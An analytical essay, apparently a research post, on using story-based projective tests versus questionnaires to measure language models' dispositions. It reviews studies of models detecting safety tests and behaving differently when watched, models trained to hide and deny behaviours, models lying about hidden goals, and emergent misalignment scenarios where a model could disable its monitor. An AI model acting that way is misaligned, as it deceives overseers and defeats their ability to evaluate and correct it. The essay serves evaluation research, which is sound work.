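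The questionnaires did worse than guessing on both risks, which suggests a problem with how the researchers converted total scores into levels. They used clinical cut-offs, while the labels came from a set of counselling dialogues with its own scale. If the cut-offs placed every character one level too high, a questionnaire could rank the characters perfectly and still assign every level wrongly. Reporting how well each test ranked the characters would have shown whether this happened.

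Questionnaires did better on personality, with an average of 0.73 errors per four-letter Myers-Briggs type. Tossing a coin for each letter would average 2 errors, and Phi-4 did slightly worse than that, with 2.20. The researchers think questionnaires have an advantage here because their wording resembles the character descriptions, so a model can match the two with little inference.

They also tested whether the risk scores would respond to a real change in a character's situation. Before the test, a sympathetic psychologist helped the character to cope and find support in a counselling conversation. The depression scores Qwen3 assigned then changed by an average of 0.80 levels, ten times the questionnaire's 0.08, but Phi-4's changed by 0.00 and Intern-S1's by 0.07. All three models scored the same responses, so most of this difference came from the scoring models and not from what the character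 wrote. Labels drawn evenly at random from four levels would produce an average change of 0.80 or more about one time in twenty.

The final scores also combine stories, inkblots and completed sentences, so even a clear success would not show that the stories were responsible. The tests always assessed an assigned character, so the experiment does not address the model's own disposition. A person with suicidal thoughts would probably hide them in a job interview, and a model that plays such a person well should hide them too. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model's own tendency to make itself look good from its accurate portrayal of a character who wants to look good.

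### Can disguise work on a model that knows the test?

Disguising what a test measures works on most people because they have never heard of the scoring rules, but a language model has probably read about them. When Wang and colleagues showed Google's Gemini a picture from the original Thematic Apperception Test, it identified the test, gave a card number and listed common interpretations. This is limited evidence because they report only this one picture, and Gemini's reply also mentioned GenPT by name, so it presumably had access to the researchers' own material.

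A model can't remember a particular card if the pictures are new, but it may still recognise the kind of test. The new pictures are mostly grey scenes with blurred, faceless figures, and the researchers gave the model the standard TAT request to describe what was happening, what led up to it, what the characters thought and felt, and how it might end. A model that knows the test could recognise it from that request alone. The researchers don't report asking any model what the new pictures were for. They have also put the pictures online, so developers may include them in future training data.

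Current models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs in one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that the safety lab Neo Research also found the ability to detect tests in several Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6.

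Researchers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects a test, since Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, did not always say so. For Mythos 5.2, the company examined the model's internal activity during its behavioural audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Anthropic did not report how the choices changed, so the figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse.

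Some experiments measure the effect. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common, and that adding such awareness made it less common. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2) a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The same statement lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

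A larger comparison at OpenAI suggests that a model's suspicion that it is being tested may matter less than what it thinks the test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling it the test's objective shifted performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. The line that made Fable 5.2 more honest could fit this pattern, since it also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

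This is the best recent argument for story tests, although none of these experiments used stories. If the result carries over to stories, a model that knows it is being tested may still write much as it normally would, provided it doesn't know that someone will score its stories for power.

But the same result creates a new difficulty, because a model that misidentifies the test's purpose may distort its stories in some other way. It may invent a palace coup if it treats the pictures as a test of creativity, or leave out all conflict if it treats them as a test for harmful content, and either change would affect the power score. With a questionnaire, researchers at least know which way the answers are likely to shift, but with a disguised test they have to work out which purpose each model inferred.

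One way to avoid suspicion is to use real users' requests for fiction. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a similar method, in which a new model continues real conversations from a model already in use, with identifying details removed. A user's request for a story about two colleagues and a difficult handover is very close to a TAT picture, and it contains no unusual instructions for the model to recognise. Researchers would need many such requests and would have to give every model the same ones.

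### An experiment that could settle it

A convincing test would have to give models a reason to look good, and vary which answer looks good. Suppose researchers have 50 models write stories and complete a questionnaire about power under four conditions. The first two conditions are identical and neutral. In the third, a company says it will reject any assistant that likes to take control. In the fourth, the company says it wants an assistant that takes charge. The researchers do not tell the models how the stories will be scored.

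The analysis first compares the two neutral conditions. If the models rank in much the same order in both, with a correlation of perhaps .80, the story test is stable enough to interpret the other results. If they don't, a lack of change under the other conditions could be noise, as it may be in GenPT.

The researchers would then compare how far the scores move. Suppose the questionnaire average falls from 2.5 to 1.5 when the company dislikes control and rises to 4 when the company wants control, while the average number of power marks per story stays near 1.2. The pull to look good would then have changed the questionnaire scores but had little effect on the stories. If the marks instead fell to 0.3 in the first case and rose to 2.5 in the second, the models would have matched their stories to the company's preference without seeing the manual, and the main reason for preferring stories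 would no longer hold.

In a fifth condition, researchers could tell the models that the stories measure power, to test whether the method depends on hiding its purpose. If scores changed only in this condition, story tests would work only as long as models didn't guess their purpose, and researchers would have to repeat the check with every new generation of models.

Stable scores alone would not show that story tests resist the pull to look good. A model that learned in training to write only gentle characters would get the same low power score in every condition, even if it regularly took over shared tasks. The strongest result for story tests would be that scores collected under pressure to look good still predicted takeovers in separate tasks, while questionnaire ratings collected under the same pressure no longer did.

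## Whether a model's story expresses the model or a role

A power score might describe only the character Ruth, even if no employer's preference could shift it. Story tests depend on the projective hypothesis, which holds that storytellers put their own concerns into their characters. When Marta writes that Ruth kept talking until Daniel gave way, some of Ruth's wish to prevail is supposed to be Marta's.

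A person's story can plausibly reveal their motives because a picture leaves most of the story open, and the writer has to supply the rest. McClelland and Atkinson's hungry participants wrote about food. But not every story reflects its writer's motives, and crime novelists write about murder without wanting to kill anyone.

With a model, it is less clear who the storyteller is. When a user asks Claude for a story, the Assistant, which is itself a persona, writes about a second character, Ruth. The story's power content could come from a tendency that the underlying model carries into every persona, from one specific to the Assistant, or just from what a story about a meeting requires. A company deciding whether to give the Assistant a budget should care about the first two and can ignore the third.

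### Why a model might put itself into its characters

The same parameters produce the behavior of both the Assistant and the characters it writes. If training has made the Assistant likely to take charge whenever it shares a task, the same adjustments may make Ruth more likely to do so too.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview contains some evidence of this overlap. Researchers used stories about characters with particular emotions to find the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. The same patterns then appeared while the Assistant was working. In one run, a broken tool returned nothing 847 times in a row, and the pattern for desperation gradually strengthened as the model tried ever stranger workarounds. Artificially strengthening such patterns can also change what a model does. What a model has learned about desperate characters therefore seems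 to influence its own behavior.

However, Anthropic warns that these patterns respond to any character in the text, including the user, not just the Assistant. If the pattern for anger appears while the model is writing about Ruth, a researcher can't tell from it whether anyone besides Ruth is angry.

Models also play some roles badly, which may reveal something about the models themselves. *The Storyteller in the Model* (Rigby, Saremi and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which models portrayed kind characters well but did steadily worse as the characters became more villainous. They tended to replace subtle malice with crude aggression, and deceit with open moralising. In a sense, a model that can't keep its own tendencies out of a villain is projecting them onto the character. But the researchers who ran the experiment attribute the failures to safety training, which may restrict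 what a model writes without affecting what it does elsewhere.

### What the genre and the corpus supply

A user who asks for a heist story will get a ringleader who gives orders, whichever model writes it. If the user also specifies the character, as the GenPT researchers did, the story's content mostly reflects the request. A model given no such instructions has still learned from a vast number of stories in which a hero faces an opponent and wins. Rigby and colleagues suspect that these conventions also influence models' ordinary answers, though they acknowledge that later training changes models so much that it is hard to trace a habit back to the text they first learned from.

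People learn from stories too, and psychologists deal with this by comparing people who have seen the same picture. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison between models. A language model worked out the premise of each of 10,272 published short stories, and five models each wrote a story from every premise. With the originals, this gave 61,608 stories averaging about 5,000 words.

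A language model rated every story on 304 features. The researchers set aside the features about style, such as sentence rhythm, and kept 257 about plot, characters, the order of events and similar matters. Using only these, a classifier picked the correct source out of six for 68.4% of the stories it had not seen before, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

Events escalated less in Claude's stories than in any other source's. Gossip drove the plot in 64% of GPT's stories and in 44% to 55% of those from the other sources. Gemini's stories had a bleak and oppressive setting 88% of the time. Kimi's stories had no distinctive features, and the classifier often confused them with Gemini's and DeepSeek's.

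The models resembled one another more than they resembled the human authors. A protagonist's choices settled the plot in 69% of the models' stories, compared with 46% of the human ones, and the narrator explained the theme in 77%, compared with 52%. The difference in how plots were settled could distort a motive score. Protagonists who settle the plot themselves probably act forcefully more often, so under Winter's manual all five models might seem to have a strong power motive by human standards, when they only share a convention about how plots end.

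### Is a stable style evidence of a motive?

Claude's tendency to keep events calm is a disposition, since it persists across thousands of premises. But we can recognise a person's handwriting without learning what the person wants. The quiet plots might come from a general tendency to calm things down, or from training that rewarded a certain kind of literary short story, and the classifier would work equally well in either case. If the first explanation is right, Claude should also do more than other models to calm a quarrel between two users.

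A model's style may also vary less than the content that motive scorers count. In *Style over Story* (2025), Jung, Choi and colleagues had six models plan stories by choosing from 200 requirements. In the main version, each model chose 20 from a list in random order. The models chose requirements about style, such as tone and narration, 78% more often than requirements about events. When the instructions asked for creativity, this preference hardly changed, but choices about characters fell by 29% and choices about events by 19%. This evidence is indirect because the models selected requirements but didn't write the stories. It suggests that a model's fiction could seem very consistent to a researcher even if the characters' actions, which Winter's manual scores, depended heavily on the wording of the request.

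A further difficulty is that models' stories vary little. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 models the beginnings of professional short stories and compared each model's next sentence with the author's. The author's sentence was typically two to four times as surprising as the model's, measured by the model's own probabilities. Part of this gap arises because a model tends to assign high probability to its own sentences. But the models' sentences were also more predictable from the preceding story on a measure that corrects for this. The gap was larger in models trained to follow instructions or to reason than in the versions that had only been pre-trained.

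This weakens the argument that free text gives a model more room to vary than a rating scale does. If post-training has made it very likely that the story will end with Ruth offering to help Daniel, the ending is not much more informative than a rating that is nearly always 2. Low variety makes a model's average score more precise, but it also leaves fewer differences between models for the score to measure.

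### Models as therapy clients

Some researchers ask models for their own life story instead of a story about an invented character. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, researchers told ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that the models were therapy clients and asked them questions from a list written for human therapists, about early years, relationships, failures and fears. Each model's sessions lasted up to four weeks. As the therapist, the researchers promised to keep the client "safe, supported and heard", partly to build trust they could later use to get around the models' safeguards. The models then filled in more than a dozen questionnaires on topics such as anxiety, shame and personality, still in the client's role.

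The models described their training as if it were a life story. Gemini compared pre-training to waking up among a billion televisions, described the people who rated its answers as strict parents, and wrote that it would "rather be useless than be wrong". Grok described frustration with invisible walls, and ChatGPT described the strain of having to both help people and refuse them. Claude declined to be a client and turned the conversation to the researchers' wellbeing.

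The questionnaire results depended heavily on how the researchers presented the questions. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, one version each of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini scored 7 when the questions came one at a time. When the whole questionnaire came at once, ChatGPT and Grok scored 0 and Gemini scored 16. In that second condition, ChatGPT and Grok often named the test and gave the healthiest answers.

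The first version of the paper argued that all this went beyond role-play. A 2026 revision tested the claim in 525 further sessions. One experiment varied the therapist's manner but kept the anxiety questions the same, with 25 sessions for each manner.

| Interviewer's manner | Average anxiety score (0 to 21) |
|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 |
| Restating each answer in more balanced terms, as in cognitive therapy | 14.0 |
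| Neutral | 0.04 |
| Declining to get emotionally involved | 0.00 |

A score of 10 or more counts as at least moderate anxiety in people. The models' reported anxiety came and went with the interviewer's manner, as one would expect if it belonged to the role of a client with a sympathetic therapist. Recognising the questionnaire can't explain the difference, because the models recognised it in all 100 sessions.

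The researchers still concluded that something stable lay beneath the role, because the 11 motifs they coded kept appearing when they removed parts of the therapy setting. Starting a new conversation for every question made little difference to the total, and neither did telling the models partway through that their emotional account was inaccurate. When the models had to describe themselves in the third person and without emotion, shame disappeared, but 99% of the answers still mentioned limits or constraints and 60% mentioned training.

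But several of the motifs are true of language models, since developers do train them, evaluate them and restrict what they say. A model has no childhood, so when asked about its early years it has little to talk about except training. An accurate technical answer would therefore score on some of the same motifs as a confession of trauma. The content that persisted through every change was mostly factual, while the emotional content that made the first results striking depended on the setting.

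One of the paper's main comparisons is also weak evidence that the pattern doesn't build up from the conversation. The first answer contained 2.33 motifs on average, whether or not the model would be able to see its earlier answers later in the session. The researchers treat this match as evidence against build-up, but no model has earlier answers at the first question, so the two conditions are identical at that point and should match whatever the explanation. The useful finding is that the motifs were there from the start, though this would also be true if the first question had prompted them.

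The three models' motif profiles were nearly identical, with similarities of .947 to .971 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Gemini's profile had more shame, Grok's more vigilance and ChatGPT's more constraint. Models from three companies might share a disposition because their training is similar. The similarity could also come from stories in their training data about artificial minds that resent their makers. The sessions can't distinguish these explanations because every session had an AI system talking about itself.

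### Twenty hours with a psychiatrist

For its April 2026 report, Anthropic asked an outside psychiatrist to assess an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The psychiatrist used a psychodynamic approach, in which a person says whatever comes to mind, however impolite or nonsensical, and the clinician looks for hidden conflicts. This approach rests on much the same assumption as the projective hypothesis. The assessment took about 20 hours, divided into blocks of four to six hours, each consisting of half-hour sessions. The model could see earlier sessions in the same block but nothing from previous blocks.

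The psychiatrist identified three main concerns: being alone and lacking continuity, uncertainty about its identity, and a compulsion to perform and earn its worth. The model mostly showed curiosity and anxiety. The psychiatrist judged its personality relatively healthy, with good impulse control and a clear sense of reality, but noted exaggerated worry and compulsive compliance.

To compare models, the psychiatrist also wrote 400 emotionally charged prompts meant to provoke psychological defences, such as denial, and 75 control prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers and found a defence in 2% of Mythos Preview's responses, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4 and 4% for Claude Opus 4.6. The decline could mean that newer models have less to defend against or that they write more like people who have had good therapy.

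Anthropic calls the assessment exploratory. It says that the psychodynamic concepts were a way to interpret the conversations, not evidence that the model works like a human mind, and that the effects on behaviour are hard to predict. The report describes only one psychiatrist's interpretation, so we don't know whether a second clinician would have found the same concerns. There was also no comparison interview in which the model played somebody else. If Mythos Preview had shown the same fear of worthlessness during 20 hours as a fictional accountant, it would be much harder to attribute that fear to the role.

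The psychiatrist made predictions, which most story studies don't. One was that the model would have distress rooted in fear of failure and a need to be useful, and would probably suppress it in order to perform. Other evidence in the report fits the first half. The model expressed negative emotion in 1% to 2% of cases in real use, almost always when it was failing at a task. But the second half makes the prediction hard to refute, because a calm manner, taken as suppression, would confirm it just as visible frustration would. A better prediction would specify a behaviour, such as the model working longer on a hopeless task when a user has said its work is useless.

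### Models that have learned how to talk about themselves

Developers can train a model in how to answer questions about its own nature. Anthropic does this by training Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which says that Claude's moral status is uncertain. Mythos Preview expressed great uncertainty about its moral status in all of the company's automated interviews. When researchers estimated which training examples had contributed most to such statements, they often found material written to shape Claude's character, including material on this uncertainty. In 83% of the interviews, the model also said that its self-reports might be unreliable because they came from training, but this statement may have come from training too.

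Eleos AI Research, an outside group whose findings appear in the same report, conducted 259 interviews by hand. It found that the model's descriptions of itself closely followed the part of the constitution on Claude's nature. The model's stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted its choices. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

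In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, the blogger thezvi argues that a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, had probably learned to tell its examiners what they wanted to hear. The model rated its own circumstances at 4.5 out of 7, higher than any earlier Claude model did, but its internal signs of emotion had not become correspondingly more positive. Anthropic said it could not tell whether the model was calm about its situation or had learned to set its own interests aside. The blogger also allows that the model may really be more content when it is under examination.

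The disagreement is partly about how to interpret consistency. Newer Claude models change their answers less when an interviewer asks leading questions. Anthropic treats this as a reason for slightly more confidence in what they say, though well-rehearsed answers should stay consistent too, just as sincere ones should. thezvi points out that some of the positively worded questions Opus 4.7 was asked would annoy most people, so a model that reacts to them as it does to neutral ones may be hiding its reaction.

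This is a reason to prefer invented stories to autobiography, since both long interviews focused on the subject training is most likely to have covered.

### Separating the author from the role

One way to check the therapy results would be to ask the same questions but change the role Gemini plays. It could answer as a warehouse robot, as a lighthouse keeper whose job is about to disappear, and as Grok. If the robot and the lighthouse keeper also describe strict parents and shame, those themes come from the kind of story being told. If the themes appear only when Gemini speaks as an AI model, and its answers as Grok sound just like its answers as itself, they may come from Gemini's idea of what AI models are like. *When AI Takes the Couch* lists alternative identities as a test for future work.

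Researchers could compare two models' invented stories, changing one condition at a time. Suppose model A's office stories contain an average of 1.2 more power marks than model B's, after correction for length. The table uses made-up figures to show how that difference might change under three explanations.

| Condition | The difference belongs to the models | It belongs to their Assistant personas | It is a habit of one genre |
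|---|---|---|---|
| Office story, written as the Assistant | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Fairy tale instead | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Daniel narrates instead of an outside narrator | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| A warm interviewer asks for the story | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Written as a retired schoolteacher | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The middle explanation would still matter in practice, because users mostly deal with the Assistant. A company could rely on the difference as long as nobody gave the models another persona. If the difference appeared only with the warm interviewer, it would reflect how the two models respond to warmth, and researchers would need to know how users talk to the models.

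The comparison requires many stories in each condition and some evidence that the persona instruction worked. If the retired schoolteacher writes exactly as the Assistant does, the instruction may just have had no effect. Personas have changed models' self-descriptions more readily than their conduct, so it would be useful to test whether stories change as readily as self-descriptions or resist change as conduct does.

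Researchers could also repeat the story test on earlier versions of the same model. If the difference between A and B was present after pre-training, the corpus is the likely source. If it appeared only during post-training, when developers train the Assistant, it is more likely to affect how the Assistant handles a shared task.

A difference that survived all these changes would come from the models themselves, but it might still be only a difference in how they write. GPT could easily keep putting gossip in its stories across genres, narrators and personas without ever passing on a rumour about a user.

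## What models with known dispositions show

Researchers can test whether a habit in a model's stories goes with a habit in its conduct by starting with a model whose disposition they already know. They can add a disposition by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples, and then see whether a test finds it. Psychologists can make someone hungry for a morning, but they can't give a child a lasting power motive and check thirty years later which test detects it.

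*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a simple check of the researchers' own tests for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what developers and users want. The researchers gave the tests to models they had deliberately trained to be misaligned, and all of these models scored much higher than they had before that training.

A model's training is an imperfect guide to its dispositions, because the model may learn more or less than its trainers intended. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026), fine-tuning on people's writing made models' questionnaire answers steadier but did not give them the intended personalities. Researchers therefore also have to check how the trained model behaves.

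### Asking a model what it has learned

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one, without ever describing the behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that a model trained to take risks could then describe its own predisposition as "risk-seeking".

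Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments with open models. In the third, the model learned to steer a person into saying a secret word.

| What the model learned | Example of a question | Answers that fitted the training |
|---|---|---|
| To take risks | Which do you prefer, risk or safety? | 100% |
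| To write insecure code | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 82% |
| To make the user say "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72% |
| To make the user say "spring" | The same kinds of question | 68% |

The model doesn't have to examine itself to answer correctly. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly all of the effect by adding one fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. Perhaps the pattern that makes a risky choice more likely also makes the word "risk" more likely. That would be enough for a test, which only requires the answer to vary with the behaviour, but the test might work only for dispositions that have a common name.

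*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also describes a later experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different considerations. The model could then report those weights accurately. This is harder to explain as a general leaning towards one word, which would not produce the right numbers.

Other trained behaviours are much harder for a model to report. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained a small Llama model to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of its ingredient lists. The share of lists that left out all five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when asked to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use and it would avoid, the model named on average only 0.16 of the five after one kind of training and 0.07 after another.

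The training probably interfered, since a model that has learned not to write "garlic" can hardly write that it avoids garlic. The trained models also became much less likely to mention any of the five ingredients when describing what a professional chef would use. A yes-or-no question would avoid this problem. When Agarwal instead asked one of the models which ingredients it would use, its answers correctly predicted 87.8% of the time whether an ingredient would appear in its recipes. Guessing from how often the model avoided each ingredient would have been right 77.4% of the time.

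### Emergent misalignment as a free-response test

In their other well-known result of 2025, Betley and colleagues found by accident that GPT-4o, after they trained it to write insecure code, also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. It is useful here because researchers measure it by scoring free responses, much as psychologists score stories.

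The usual test has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. A scoring model, typically GPT-4o, rates each response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, count a response as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) requires a coherence score of at least 70, so a malicious but rambling response with a coherence score of 60 would count only under the first rule.

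Researchers also disagree about which content should count. A model trained on risky financial advice will probably give a bad answer about making money quickly, but that answer may only repeat its training. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) therefore counts only responses outside the subject of the training data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) uses 44 questions, about five of them on power, including one about what the model would do as ruler of the world. It counts a wish for more power as misaligned only if the response is malicious or promotes something illegal or unethical. A scorer using Winter's manual might well mark a response for power even if it met neither condition.

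The effect can be large. When Tagade and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in art and music, its average score on four measures of misalignment rose from 0.03 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. The measures were the eight questions, a test of truthfulness, and two scenarios in which the model could disable the system monitoring it or frame a colleague. The effect is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code.

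The scoring is only moderately accurate. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rated 200 responses by hand. Their scores correlated with their scoring model's at .60, though they call this reliable.

Their main result matters more for story tests. Misalignment weakened as questions became less similar to the training data, as measured by the original model's internal activity. The average correlation between distance from the training data and harmful responses was −.73, though it seems to describe groups of up to 20 questions and is probably weaker for single ones. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, with the same content roughly halved the rate of misaligned responses.

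A story test could therefore miss a trained disposition just because a request for a story looks nothing like the training examples, and a questionnaire could miss one for the same reason. If only one test detects a disposition, researchers have to check which one was more like the training data.

### Self-ratings and free responses from the same models

The most direct comparison of self-ratings with free responses in trained models is Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff's *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026). They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code, then retrained each model on correct answers or secure code. This gave 15 versions, including the three original models.

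Each version gave ten responses to each of 320 provocative prompts. A scoring model rated the responses for harm, and the researchers kept the worst one for each prompt. They also had each version describe itself in several ways, such as choosing between "harmless" and "harmful" or giving a number. The table shows averages over the three sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original models averaged .07 for harm in their responses.

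| Training | Harm in free responses | Self-rated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | .71 | .62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | .43 | .14 |
| Insecure code | .39 | .36 |
| Then secure code | .24 | .23 |

Across the 15 versions, the two measures had a rank correlation of .79. That is high, but the versions differed enormously, and a measure that can distinguish very different versions may still be useless for detecting small differences.

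The second row of the table is less reassuring. Retraining reduced harm in the largest model's responses to .18, so the two smaller models must still have averaged about .56. Their self-ratings can't have averaged more than .21, because the average self-rating for all three models was .14. A developer who asked these two models about themselves would have concluded that the retraining had mostly worked.

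Vaugrante and colleagues also tried open-ended questions, such as what intentions the model would have without guidelines. They dropped them because many answers were ambiguous or random and hard to classify. None of the 2026 studies described here tested trained models both with a questionnaire and by having them write stories about invented characters.

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) made the closest comparison in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*. They fine-tuned models to have particular personality traits and tested them with a questionnaire, short descriptions of situations, and essays. Some essay prompts asked for a story, for example about a time the writer felt out of their comfort zone. Fine-tuning strongly changed the questionnaire answers but had less effect on the essays and the responses to the situations.

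This result favors the questionnaire less than it seems to, because the model was trained on questionnaire items. It saw statements such as "I hate new ideas and artistic things" and learned whether to agree. The essay scores were also unreliable, because the software that produced them was right only 61% of the time when judging whether a human writer was high or low on a trait.

The same researchers got the opposite result for emotions. They trained a Llama model on sentences rewritten in an emotional tone. It then expressed the intended emotion in 73.5% of its free responses but picked that emotion from a list only 46.7% of the time. Some of the free responses continued ambiguous situations, such as stepping onto a stage as the crowd falls silent, which are much like TAT pictures described in words. But the score also includes direct self-descriptions and invented memories, and an emotion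 is a passing state rather than a disposition. In both experiments, the test that most resembled the training did best, so neither shows which method is better in general.

There is better evidence that stories can convey a known personality when the model is given a description of it. Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, used the questionnaire scores of 290 real people. One model turned each person's scores into a description of about 1,000 words, a second used the description to play that person in a life-story interview, and a third predicted the person's questionnaire answers from the interview alone. The recovered scores correlated with the real ones at .75. Scoring the descriptions directly gave .88, so little information was lost in the interviews.

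But these models were following detailed instructions about whom to play, so the result doesn't show that a disposition from training appears in stories when nobody asks for it.

### Models that have learned to deny it

In 2025 Samuel Marks and others reported an audit of a model that had been trained to conceal an objective when it answered as the Assistant. Because asking the Assistant was not enough, the auditors also had the model write the user's next message or continue plain text without the usual chat format, where the training to conceal the objective might not apply.

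Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 models to test such methods. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. At first the models often readily admitted the behaviour, so the researchers trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

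The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. It rarely got a confession, but it could see flattery in the model's replies. Success rose to 58.0% when a second model helped it write many varied openings for the tested model to continue as plain text. This beat every other method, including several that examined the models' internal activity.

This result may give story tests only limited support, even though continuing a text is much closer to writing a story than to answering a questionnaire. Nearly all the improvement came from models that had learned their behaviour by reading documents about it, and on those models the method succeeded more than 80% of the time. Given a plain text to continue, such a model may write another document like the ones it was trained on. The method helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour,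 and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing.

Training can also make models more willing to confess. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), models instructed to pursue a hidden goal lied about it when questioned. Researchers then trained the models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them, which also made the models admit to hidden goals. Questioning detected none of the goals before this training and nearly all of them afterward. A questionnaire score therefore depends on a model's willingness to admit a disposition as well as on the disposition itself, so researchers have to vary the two separately.

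### A fair comparison

Suppose researchers choose three dispositions that resemble the motives in story manuals: taking control of shared work, seeking company, and improving work beyond what anyone requested. Each disposition can be absent, mild or strong, which gives 27 combinations, and the researchers train two models for each. They then copy all 54 models and train the copies to deny all three dispositions. Some copies won't have a disposition they deny, so a denial alone won't show whether a model has it.

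The models learn from examples of behaviour in one kind of work, such as scheduling. The training data contain no questionnaires, stories or descriptions of the behaviour, because any of these could give one test an advantage. Each model then takes three tests:

- a questionnaire with general and specific statements
- a hundred stories about pictures, which scorers code without knowing which model wrote them
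- a set of tasks unlike the training, such as dividing a budget with another AI system

The tasks still have an advantage, because the models learned their dispositions from examples of conduct. Researchers could train a second batch of models on examples of advice to users and trust only the results that hold in both batches.

Researchers can now grade each test by how well its scores correlate with how strongly the models were trained to have a disposition. They also need to check for false alarms, because a story test that finds a need for control in every model would detect all the models trained to have it, along with the models that weren't. If stories and questionnaires disagree, researchers can tell whether one of the tests is noisy, distorted or measuring something else. The low correlation between the two tests in people doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

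The most informative result would come from the models trained to deny their dispositions. If their story scores still matched their training but their questionnaire scores no longer did, the stories would have revealed dispositions that the questionnaire missed. If neither matched any more, training the models to deny a disposition would also have removed it from their fiction.

### Separating a disposition from a habit of one method

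In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and arranging all the correlations in a grid. The table shows this kind of grid for two of the three dispositions, using invented figures for the 54 models trained to deny.

| | Control, questionnaire | Company, questionnaire | Control, stories | Company, stories | Control, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
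| Company, questionnaire | .65 | | | | |
| Control, stories | .15 | .12 | | | |
| Company, stories | .10 | .18 | .10 | | |
| Control, tasks | .14 | .10 | **.60** | .08 | |
| Company, tasks | .09 | .16 | .05 | **.55** | .12 |

The two correlations in bold are between stories and tasks for the same disposition. They are well above zero, as expected if both methods detect it. They are also higher than the correlations between control and company across the two methods (.05 and .08), within the stories (.10) and within the tasks (.12). In this example, the stories measure two separate dispositions.

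The questionnaire does not separate the two dispositions. Its scores for control barely correlate with the task results (.14) but correlate strongly with its own scores for company (.65). Because the researchers trained the two dispositions independently, the strong correlation can't mean that models that like control also tend to like company, as it could in people. It probably arises because some models learned to deny their dispositions more thoroughly than others, and each model denies both to a similar degree.

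If the habit affected the stories instead, perhaps because some models write richer ones, the high figure would be the one between control and company in the stories.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied these comparisons to models playing assigned characters. Different methods of measuring the same trait nearly always agreed better than chance, with an average correlation of .73. But only 68% of the tests met all three of Campbell and Fiske's requirements. In many of the rest, different traits measured by the same method correlated at least as strongly as the same trait measured by different methods.

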